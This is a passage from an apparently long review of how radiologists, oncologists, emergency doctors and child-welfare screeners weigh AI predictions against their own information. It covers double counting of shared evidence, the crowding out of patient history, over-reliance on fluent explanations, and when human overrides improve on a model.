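Automation neglect cannot by itself explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate. A radiologist who gives new evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. In the pneumonia example, 59% is worse than 80% but better than 50%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if she gives her own information full weight, she changes a decision because of the AI only when correct updating would have changed it too.

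The harm comes from signal dependence neglect, the double counting described earlier. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so her own estimate already reflects much of what the AI detects.

Suppose that 15% of patients have a cloudy patch that counts as a finding, which is about the true rate in the experiment. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI gives 30%. The AI usually gives a higher prediction for X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist, so its 30% is a reason for doubt, even though it is above the base rate and, taken alone, would multiply the odds of the finding by about 2.4. If the finding is present in 45% of patients with this pair of estimates, she should lower hers to 45%. If she ignores the overlap between her estimate and the AI's and uses the estimated weights, she raises it to 64%.

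When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised radiologists' estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the updating equation. The version in which radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own fitted far better than the two in which they allowed for it. It still fitted best after recalibration, so the evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect.

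The same model can predict when the AI will help and when it will do harm. In about 25% of readings, a radiologist who ignores the overlap moves her assessment in the right direction and not too far. The AI reduced error in these readings by 11.1 percentage points. In another 22%, she moves it in the wrong direction, and the AI increased error by 4.3 points. In the remaining 54%, she moves it in the right direction but may go too far, and the AI increased error by 3.3 points. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly.

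Discounting the AI makes a radiologist's estimate more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. If she had ignored the 30% prediction altogether, setting b to zero and leaving d unchanged, her estimate would have been 59%, closer to the correct 45% than the 64% she reached. If she had given it full weight, she would have reached 78%. But in the pneumonia example, ignoring the AI would have left her at 50% when the correct answer was 80%. A notice that simply made radiologists trust the AI less would therefore reduce the harm from double counting, but radiologists would also use less of the AI's new information.

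### Does the AI crowd out the history?

The radiologist's own odds in the equation combine what she saw on the X-ray with what she read in the history. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that AI changes the balance between the two. In its experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. The AI reduced the value they got from the history about 2.6 times as much as a Bayesian benchmark would justify.

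Radiologists can reasonably give a patient's history somewhat less weight when they use the AI. A history is most useful when the X-ray is ambiguous. If the AI makes the reading of the X-ray more precise, less ambiguity remains, so a radiologist who follows Bayes' rule will rely less on the history.

Suppose the history is worth 10 units of accuracy without the AI and should be worth 8 with it. A fall 2.6 times as large would leave the history worth 4.8. If it should be worth 6 with the AI, the same multiple would mean a fall of 10.4 units, and the radiologist would do slightly worse with the history than without it. The multiple alone is not enough to tell which example is closer to what happens in practice.

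The paper's other main result is that the loss occurs in the cases where the history was most valuable. Without the AI, the history brought radiologists closer to a fully informed benchmark mainly in those cases. Radiologists who had both the history and the AI moved further from the benchmark in those same cases, which is the opposite of what selective reliance would produce.

If researchers pick out the cases in which the history seemed most valuable, some will have been selected by chance, and the history will seem less valuable in any new set of readings, with or without an AI. To rule out this effect, researchers need to measure the value of the history in one set of readings and test its use in another.

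The INSEAD researchers attribute the loss to attention rather than effort. Radiologists remained active but engaged less with the history, and their estimates stayed closer to the AI's. Reading times in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues are compatible with this. The history added about 8 seconds to a two-and-a-half-minute reading without AI, and about 7 seconds with it. But total time cannot show whether radiologists spent those seconds on the doctor's note or on the list of predictions.

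The loss appeared at every level of ambiguity and in all but the most skilled groups of radiologists, so it would be hard to predict who needs protecting from it. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same experiment as Agarwal and colleagues and likewise found that neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted how much the AI would help them.

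Radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also let it crowd out the history. These findings are compatible because the weight d covers all of a radiologist's own information. Suppose the history supplies 30% of the log odds in her own estimate for a patient, and the X-ray supplies the rest. A d of 0.87 could mean that she counts each at 87% of its value, or that she counts the X-ray in full and the history at only 57%. She would be underusing the AI in both cases, but in the second she would also be neglecting the history, which the AI has not read.

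### A null average and a large loss

Agarwal and colleagues found no significant interaction between the AI and the patient's history. On average, the history reduced error by 0.9 percentage points without the AI and 0.8 with it. This appears at first to conflict with the INSEAD result.

The average difference of 0.1 points has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.9. The AI could have eliminated the entire benefit of the history without the experiment detecting it. The comparison also depends on the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the view of participants who had read the history as the standard, the benefit of the history fell from 1.4 points without the AI to 0.7 with it, although this difference could also be due to chance.

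An average can also conceal opposite changes in different patients. Suppose that without the AI, the history reduces error by 4.5 points in 20 of every 100 patients and makes no difference in the other 80, for an average benefit of 0.9 points. Suppose that with the AI, the history increases error by 1.5 points in the 20, because radiologists skim and misjudge it, and reduces error by 1.5 points in the 80, because it helps them dismiss the AI's false alarms. The average benefit is still 0.9 points, but the history now increases error in the patients it helped most without the AI. The real changes may not cancel exactly, and an average this imprecise could also hide an overall loss.

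Other data also suggest that the value of a history varies greatly. *CheXthought* (2026) is a large collection of chest X-rays for which radiologists and trainees recorded their reasoning. They mentioned the clinical context in 55% of the cases where it was available. They were right in 29.4% of the cases where they mentioned it, compared with 24.9% where they did not. The difference was largest for a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and cloudiness in the lung, which the referring doctor's request often names or strongly implies. For some other findings, accuracy was lower when they mentioned the context. They chose when to mention it, so the differences may partly reflect which cases were easier.

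The INSEAD experiment has the same basic design as the one by Agarwal and colleagues. If it uses the same readings, the two papers are different analyses of one experiment, and the loss still needs to be confirmed in new data. If the readings are new, the result is stronger evidence.

Researchers can already examine the question further using the data from Agarwal and colleagues, which are available on request under the name Collab-CXR. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) counts 314,400 recorded probabilities in the data for findings with AI predictions. That paper pools readings with and without the history, while *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses only readings without it. Researchers could instead estimate b separately for the two kinds of reading, then compare patients whose notes were detailed with patients whose notes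 said little more than "Trauma".

### From an experiment to a reading room

Radiologists who use an AI every day may come to reject fewer of its findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists at a hospital system while it introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The study covered more than 100,000 scans. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

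A radiologist in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues read at most a few hundred X-rays and had no such period to get used to the AI, so the low weight of 0.26 may be typical of people who have just started using a new tool. But a falling rate of rejection does not show that radiologists had learned to use the AI well. They may have found that it was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its output. If they were checking less, they might also have been reading less of the history.

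### All of the radiologists knew

Some participants had only the X-ray, while others also had the patient's history. All of them already knew that the AI had not read the history, so comparing the two groups cannot show the effect of finding this out.

Knowing what the AI lacked was not enough to make radiologists combine the information correctly. They had all passed the quiz, and the instructions covered both what the AI lacked and the fact that it was reading the same X-ray as they were, but they still counted the X-ray twice. The instructions did not show them how to work out how much the AI added to their own reading, and a list of a model's inputs would not either.

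The information may still have helped, because radiologists without it might have done worse. The participants learned about the omission before they began and then read at least 50 patients' cases. This is closer to the single notice in the housing experiment by Holstein and colleagues than to the repeated reminders. A reminder next to each prediction might have kept the radiologists' attention on the history.

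It is also unclear how a group who had not been told that the AI used only the image would have behaved. About 60% of participants had used AI tools for radiology before, and many of them might have guessed this. Others might have thought the AI lacked more information than it did, and given it less weight than the participants who knew exactly what was missing. Assuming that the AI has already taken a patient's cough into account seems more dangerous, but nobody who passed the quiz should have made that mistake.

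## When do clinicians fail to notice that a cue is missing?

Agarwal and colleagues made sure their radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray. A clinician on a ward may never learn what information a model uses, and may assume that its output takes into account everything known about the patient. Or the advice may draw her attention away from the patient, so that she misses a cue she could have used.

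Studies of bad advice are evidence of these failures only if the clinician knew something the model did not. If both had the same information, a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation has relied on it too much, but no cue was missing.

### Not knowing what the tool uses

The most detailed account of people who don't know their tool's inputs comes from child welfare. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors who handle reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's screening tool uses public records to score each child's risk of future placement in care from 1 to 20. The call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. To dismiss a report with a score of 18 or more, the supervisor has to go through a formal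 override.

Most of these workers had used the tool for years but knew very little about how it worked or what data it used. One asked the interviewer which factors went into the score. The screen showed only a number, or a message that made the decision mandatory. The county publishes documentation but deliberately tells its own staff little, because the designers worried that staff who knew the inputs would enter data to get the score they wanted. That worry had some basis, since one worker, who correctly believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was wary of entering too many allegations in case they raised it unfairly.

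The workers tried to find out for themselves what affected the tool's score. They bet on what the next score would be, and they ran the tool with and without a particular relative included to see how the score changed. Many of their conclusions were right, for example that repeated reports about a family raise the score.

Other beliefs were wrong. One call screener said that the allegations had no effect on the score, then added new allegations of neglect and substance abuse to a case and saw the score rise. Someone who holds that belief is likely to count the allegations twice, once in the score and once in their own judgment. A supervisor made the opposite mistake of thinking that high scores were partly due to families receiving public assistance. The tool had stopped using welfare records in 2018, so this belief gave the supervisor an outdated reason to discount high scores. Workers also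 believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, but adding children lowers it.

The workers had information that the tool lacked, and they noticed some of the gaps. In one case, the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit and gave a low score, but the workers sent the case for investigation anyway. Workers may have noticed other gaps without acting on them. Some said they had gone along with scores they disagreed with because an analytics team monitored how often staff overrode the tool. Following a score is therefore weak evidence that a worker failed to notice missing information.

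*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), a follow-up paper by the same team, argues that the lack of opportunities to learn about the tool limited workers' ability to decide how far to rely on it. Workers were also unsure how to combine its long-term predictions with their judgement of whether a child was safe now. A worker who departs from a high score because the child is in no immediate danger may seem to be correcting for a missing cue, when she is judging present safety rather than the long-term risk the tool predicts.

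The interviews covered 13 people at one agency, and interviews can't measure how often a wrong belief changed a decision. Clinicians may know more about simple tools such as NEWS2. But a sepsis model that uses dozens of variables from the record is more like the Allegheny tool, and a nurse who sees only its score could easily hold the same kinds of false belief.

### An answer to the whole question

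Clinicians can repeat a model's mistakes even when they have more information than the model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They had each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, while the AI rated the same three diagnoses from the X-ray.

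Each participant diagnosed two patients without the AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction.

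Without the AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, even though the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the oldest patients, that should have exposed the problem. The heat maps may have made no difference to accuracy with the biased model, since the data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

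These clinicians had information the model lacked. Suppose an 84-year-old man has swollen ankles, no fever and blood results typical of heart failure, and the biased model rates pneumonia as highly likely because of his age. A clinician who weighs those findings properly should not be misled much. The drop in accuracy shows that having the extra information was not enough to protect participants from a bad prediction.

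It is less clear that participants failed to notice what the model was missing. The standard model also lacked laboratory results, yet it made them more accurate. The harm came from the bias the researchers added. A participant could have known that the AI had only the X-ray and still trusted its reading too much. Jabbour and colleagues varied the explanation and the quality of the model, but not what participants knew about its inputs, so their results cannot show whether participants overlooked the missing information or knew about it and trusted the AI too much anyway.

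Clinicians may have overlooked the missing blood results partly because the model rated the same diagnoses they had to judge, so its rating could pass for a complete answer. If it had reported only a cloudy patch at the base of the right lung, they would have had to combine that finding with the blood results to reach a diagnosis. The heat map showed which part of the X-ray had affected the rating, but not that the model had never received the blood results.

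### Fluent explanations

Language models can present a diagnosis with a written argument for it, and the argument may seem to cover everything relevant. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that such fluent arguments make people more likely to accept wrong advice, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

A study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 comes close to testing this directly. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and confidence. Some participants also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The AI was right about ten of each person's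 12 images. The table shows how the AI's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The extra harm from wrong advice, compared with the bare prediction, was barely statistically significant. Because the AI was usually right, people with written explanations still gained the most overall. By these figures, a written explanation is better for lay people than the bare prediction if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

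Xu and colleagues suggest that a language model persuades people because it offers a "seemingly complete diagnostic story", while a heat map leaves them to work out what it means. Such a story could also hide a missing cue, because an explanation based on a photograph might not mention that nobody supplied the patient's age or said whether the mole had grown. The experiment showed over-reliance in general but did not test this possibility, because participants saw only the photograph and had no information about the patient that the AI lacked.

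The study also included 153 primary care doctors, who had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, with or without a written explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise. That conclusion may be too generous, because the doctors' first answer without the AI was right only 11.5% of the time, which left them little accuracy to lose. A doctor who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Medical students relied on the AI more than doctors did on the same task, which is some evidence that expertise helps. The doctors also had only the photographs, so they had no missing cue to notice either.

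Experience only partly protected clinicians from wrong suggestions, even in a task they normally do well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones. The suggestions were simulated, and the radiologists had no other information about the patients with which to check them, so this is again evidence of over-reliance in general rather than of a failure to notice a missing cue.

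Training in the use of AI does not prevent the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

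The doctors who received sound recommendations in all six cases had an average reasoning score of 84.9%, and those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the sound advice in the other three cases helped both groups equally, the difference in the flawed cases was about 28 points.

Some of this gap may reflect the benefit of sound advice rather than harm from flawed advice. Qazi and colleagues compared the two but had no group that worked without advice, so the trial cannot show how much worse flawed advice was than none. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The cases were fictitious and existed only on paper. The doctors had no patient to look at and no facts that the model lacked, so the trial is not evidence about missing cues. It does show that doctors can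 know that AI makes mistakes and still fail to catch particular ones.

### Does advice draw attention away from the patient?

A clinician who knows exactly which cue a model lacks may still overlook it because she is concentrating on the model's advice. In the INSEAD experiment, AI predictions reduced the value radiologists got from the patient's history by more than was justified. A similar problem did not appear in an earlier experiment on hospital discharge that tested for it.

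Cox, Leeds and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of patients' hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support*, asked 38 senior medical students to decide when to send eight surgical patients home. Actors played the patients, and each was given a real patient's medical record. Half the students had a decision-support tool that used the record to estimate the chance of readmission within 30 days. On most days, the tool either recommended discharge or left the decision to the doctor. Students earned $15 for every patient they discharged who did not return to hospital.

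The actors followed one of two scripts, in which the same patient either felt well and was eager to go home or felt ill and was reluctant to leave. The record and the tool's output were identical in both versions, so the students had information that the tool lacked. The table shows how often students discharged patients on days when the tool recommended discharge. The group without the tool never saw that recommendation.

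| | Reluctant patients | Eager patients |
|---|---|---|
| Students without the tool | 25% | 51% |
| Students with the tool | 38% | 58% |

Students who had the tool still took account of what patients said. They discharged eager patients more often than the other patients by 20 percentage points, compared with 26 points among students without the tool. The tool may have weakened the influence of what patients said, but the 6-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

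Cox and colleagues also compared these decisions with those from an earlier experiment in which participants had the records but could not talk to patients. A patient's reluctance to leave reduced the odds of discharge by 67% among students with the tool and by 40% among students without it. A patient's eagerness to leave raised the odds by 31% with the tool, an increase that could be due to chance, and by 75% without it. Students with the tool therefore seem to have listened at least as carefully as the others to patients who felt unwell, and were perhaps less easily persuaded by patients who wanted to leave.

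The experiment by Cox and colleagues is good evidence that students used information from outside the tool, but it cannot show that using it improved their decisions. A random draw based on the tool's own estimate for the day of discharge decided which simulated patients returned to hospital, so what a patient said had no effect on the outcome. Patients who were reluctant to leave stayed about two days longer than eager ones, although a student who knew how the draw worked and cared only about the payment had no reason to keep them longer. With real patients, feeling ill may well predict readmission, and a doctor might respect a patient's wishes even if it did not.

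The cue was also unusually hard to miss. Students read the record and the tool's output outside the room, then interviewed and examined the patient and decided straight afterwards. A patient who says she feels too ill to go home raises the matter herself, whereas a clinician has to look for pallor or an unsteady walk. For less obvious cues, clinicians may need prompts like the reminders in Holstein and colleagues' housing experiment.

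The order in which clinicians see information may also matter. In the skin study, half of the participants saw the AI's advice before making their own decision. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among doctors with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. But the study divided 153 doctors between eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so the difference is only three or four people. The measure also includes doctors who simply did not recognise the diseases that the AI got wrong. Once everyone had seen the same material, the order made no clear difference to accuracy.

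Students in the discharge study also saw the advice first, but they then received new information from the patient, whereas participants in the skin study could only look at the same photograph again. Seeing advice first may do less harm to a doctor who is about to examine the patient than to one who will get no new information, though neither experiment compared the two situations.

The problem takes a different form when clinicians talk to a language model, because they decide what to tell it. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians use one to work through complicated written cases. The clinicians readily gave the model plenty of detail, but they tended to scan its reply for a single point of confirmation and move on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers had them first write a note to a specialist and use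 that note as the question.

Because these cases were also on paper, the study did not test whether clinicians notice that they have left out something they saw. A doctor who types her own question is well placed to know what the model lacks, but she has to remember what she omitted. She might enter the woman's oxygen level, pulse and cough but forget to mention that the woman is ashen. The model's reply may still make sense for the case she described. If she is looking only for confirmation that it is pneumonia, she has little reason to reread her question.

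## Are overrides based on unrecorded information usually right?

If a patient is ashen and a score doesn't include skin colour, a nurse has a sound reason to override the score, but she can still be wrong. Such overrides help only if clinicians have information the model lacks and use it well enough to do better than the model.

There is fairly good evidence that clinicians have relevant unrecorded information, but weaker evidence that they use it well. The most careful study of overrides, which followed bail judges, found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. None of the studies below measured how often clinicians were right when they overrode a model because of a cue they knew it lacked.

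### Patients the score cannot tell apart

A model must give the same estimate to two patients with the same recorded data, so doctors who can tell which of the two is sicker must be using unrecorded information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

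Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score does not include whether the patient takes blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding worse. The patient's record may also omit this, but a doctor can ask the patient about it.

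Alur and colleagues treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome. They counted urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, and readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes. With Y for the outcome, X for the nine inputs and D for the doctor's decision, doctors who know nothing useful beyond the inputs should satisfy:

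P(Y | X, D) = P(Y | X)

To test this, the researchers paired patients with identical inputs and swapped the doctors' decisions in randomly chosen pairs. If the equation holds, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones.

Among 1,000 pairs, a swap could change the number of errors in only 44. In these pairs, doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. In 42 of the 44, doctors had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome. Such a lopsided result would almost never occur by chance.

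The doctors' extra information may not have come from the bedside. The score sorts haemoglobin and blood pressure into bands, while a doctor can see the exact values, along with the patient's age and list of drugs. Alur and colleagues got similar results when they defined the inputs differently, but their test cannot show what information the doctors used. The decisions may not have been overrides either, since a doctor may never have calculated the score.

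### Knowing more but predicting worse

The same doctors were less accurate than a simple rule of admitting everyone with a score of 2 or more. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right. The rule would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%.

An expert can know more than an algorithm and still predict less accurately. Alur and colleagues imagine an expert who sees both a recorded factor and a hidden one, but registers only whether each is high or low. An algorithm that measures the recorded factor exactly can predict more accurately than she does, even without information about the hidden one. The doctors treating the bleeding patients also had a good reason to be less accurate overall, since sending home a patient who then bleeds is much worse than keeping a patient in hospital for an unnecessary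 night.

A hospital could try using the doctor's judgement only where it improves on the model's predictions. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted the same patients into seven groups within which no model from a chosen family of simple decision trees could do much to predict who would fare worse. They prove that using the expert's judgement within such a group reduces the mean squared error by at least about four times the square of the covariance between that judgement and the outcome. For example, a covariance of 0.05 would guarantee a reduction of about 0.01.

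The doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within the groups. But adding those decisions to the group averages reduced the mean squared error on 724 new patients only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance.

Knowing when to ask the doctor was more useful. One policy used the doctor's decision for a single group of patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. It caught 97.4% of adverse outcomes and admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not have one, while the doctors caught 99.7% and admitted 77.0%. If 420 of 1,000 patients have an adverse outcome, the policy would miss about 11 of them, compared with one for the doctors, and would admit about 311 of the others, compared with 447. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary admissions a hospital would accept to avoid sending home one more patient in danger.

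A similar trade-off appears in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), which compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were about as good as the algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. All eight algorithms gave a positive answer for 148 of the patients, or 29.6%, so within this group they could not separate the sick from the healthy. The radiologists could, to some extent. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not:

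| | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Missed, of 106 | Right in total, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists did better than every algorithm in this group, as measured by the correlation between the answers and the diagnoses. That correlation is zero for anyone who gives the same answer every time. If a hospital had let the first radiologist overrule the algorithms, it would have cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 sick ones, a net gain of one correct answer out of 148. The radiologists' judgement contained real information, but using it to override the algorithms would have made sense only if false alarms were about as harmful as missed cases, or more so.

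Like the algorithms, the radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no contextual cues. They could have done better with them, and Alur and colleagues regard the results as a lower limit on what radiologists can add.

### Predicting death from cancer

Oncologists have more information of their own, because they have often known a patient for months and can judge performance status in the consulting room. In *Comparing clinician estimates versus a statistical tool for predicting risk of death*, Herskovits, Newman and colleagues (2024) surveyed clinicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York about 1,069 admissions of cancer patients. The clinicians estimated each patient's chance of dying within 45 days, and the researchers compared these estimates with those of a model that used laboratory results, demographic details and other routine data.

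The model ranked patients better than the clinicians did, with an area under the curve of 0.834 against 0.753. Combining the two sets of estimates raised the area to 0.853. The clinicians' estimates therefore contained some information about patients that the model's did not, though it improved the ranking only a little.

The clinicians also overestimated the risk of death on average, while the model was very well calibrated. Replacing the model's estimates with the clinicians' own would have made predictions worse, despite the clinicians' extra information. The improvement came from combining the estimates statistically, and the study did not test whether clinicians could have achieved it by adjusting the model's estimate themselves.

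*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study at City of Hope in California, gives a better idea of what happens when doctor and model disagree. In the study, 74 oncologists and other cancer clinicians said whether they would be surprised if each of 2,041 patients with advanced cancer died within three months. A model made its own predictions in the background, without using the clinicians' answers or showing them its results. Clinicians assessed some patients more than once, which gave 3,099 pairs of predictions.

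The researchers set the model's threshold so that it caught the same share of deaths as the oncologists, about 30%. Of the patients the model flagged, 60.0% died within three months, compared with 34.8% of those the oncologists flagged. When both flagged a patient, the figure was 68.6%. One can reconstruct the cases of disagreement approximately from the published rates:

| Model expects death | Oncologist would not be surprised | Pairs of predictions | Died within three months |
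|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | about 85 | 69% |
| Yes | No | about 135 | about 55% |
| No | Yes | about 315 | about 26% |
| No | No | about 2,565 | about 10% |

If the oncologists had been able to override the model's warnings whenever a death would have surprised them, more than half of the patients whose warnings they overrode would have died. If they had added warnings of their own, about a quarter of the patients they added would have died. An oncologist who says that a death would not surprise her is not predicting it, and a one-in-four risk may still be reason enough to talk to the patient about it.

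The table does not prove that the oncologists had extra information. Patients they flagged died more often whether or not the model also flagged them, but those patients may also have had higher scores from the model. The table also does not show that combining the oncologists' and the model's predictions worked better than using the model alone. Requiring both to agree raised the share of warnings that were correct but caught only 12.5% of deaths. The model might have done as well on its own if it had flagged only its 85 or so highest-risk patients.

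The oncologists were also slow to change their minds. Among patients whose treatment changed and who had more than one assessment, the correct answer changed for 155, but the oncologists revised theirs for 31. Oncologists cite new treatments that a model omits as one reason they would depart from it, yet the model's advantage was larger among these patients than among the others. Much of its overall advantage, however, came from patients very close to death. Without the assessments from the last 36 days of life, the model's warnings and the oncologists' would have been about equally reliable.

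### The outcome that nobody sees

The oncologists' predictions are easy to check because the hospital finds out whether each patient died. An override is harder to check because it changes what happens to the patient.

Suppose a nurse calls the critical care team for 20 patients because they look ashen, although their scores of 5 require only a ward doctor. Two of them die, and this 10% death rate is close to the 11.3% that the Royal College of Physicians reports for patients with sepsis and a score of 5 or 6. An auditor couldn't tell from the hospital's records whether the patients' colour mattered, because the records would be identical whether or not the overrides saved lives. If six patients would have died with only a ward doctor, the nurse saved four, and the score looks accurate only because she ignored it. If two would have died either way, her overrides achieved nothing.

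Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Sometimes the outcome is missing altogether. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Hospitals usually record an outcome, but only for the treatment the patient received. When a clinician overrides a model, nobody sees what would have happened if the clinician had followed its advice.

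The nurse could also be right about the patient's risk but wrong to call the team. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that a risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, not how intervening would change the outcome. If the critical care team can do nothing more for a dying patient, a correct judgement that she is dying isn't a reason to call the team. Imai and colleagues propose scores that account for the outcomes under each possible decision.

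The X-ray comparison avoids the selective labels problem because a radiologist's reading does not change whether the lung has collapsed, and a panel of five other radiologists had judged every image. The studies of cancer patients largely avoid it too. Deaths become known regardless of what anyone predicted, and the model's predictions at City of Hope could not affect treatment because the oncologists never saw them. The oncologists' own expectations could still have affected treatment, for example by leading them to stop chemotherapy.

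The study of bleeding patients only partly avoids this problem. Emergency doctors decided whom to admit, but a specialist usually decided who needed urgent treatment, so the emergency doctor's opinion did not determine the outcome. The researchers could also see which patients came back after being sent home. But a specialist can treat only patients who are in hospital. Suppose two identical patients have bleeding that would stop without treatment, and doctors admit only one of them. If a specialist treats him, he counts as having had an adverse outcome, and the decision to admit him looks correct. Some of the 42 successful pairs may be cases like this.

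### Overruling an AI about blood clots

The problem is more serious in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study of pulmonary embolism, although that study covers far more decisions than the others. They collected 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, and had the AI's output for 53,880 of the scans. Radiologists rejected about 940 of the clots that the AI reported, and diagnosed about 850 that it had not reported.

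The radiologists' rejection rate fell from 30% to 12%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how many of the AI's findings were false. If the AI reports 100 clots each year and 12 are false alarms, then at least 18 of the 30 early rejections were mistakes, and the radiologists have since learned to trust the AI. If 30 are false alarms, they now accept at least 18 clots that do not exist. The study has no independent diagnoses to show which is true. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI, because a radiologist who overrules it and misses a clot could face a lawsuit.

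The study has follow-up scans for the 3.8% of patients who returned within 30 days. The table shows what happened to those for whom the radiologist and the AI had disagreed on the first scan. There were only 74 such patients, judging from the published percentages and test statistics.

| First scan | Patients | Second scan: both say no clot | Both say clot | Only the radiologist says clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
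| Only the radiologist diagnosed a clot | 48 | 54.2% | 14.6% | 31.2% |
| Only the AI reported a clot | 26 | 65.4% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

Second scans are only weak evidence that the radiologists were wrong about half the time when they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported. Doctors normally treat a patient with a diagnosed clot, and the clot may have gone by the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had agreed on a clot, only 36.1% of patients had a second scan that both called positive.

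The rejected findings are more informative, because a patient whose radiologist saw no clot would probably not have been treated for one. About two-thirds of these patients had a clear second scan, which suggests the radiologists were often right to overrule the AI. The other third may have had a clot the radiologist missed or developed one later. These figures are not enough to establish how often radiologists are right, because they cover only 26 patients, who presumably came back because something was still wrong.

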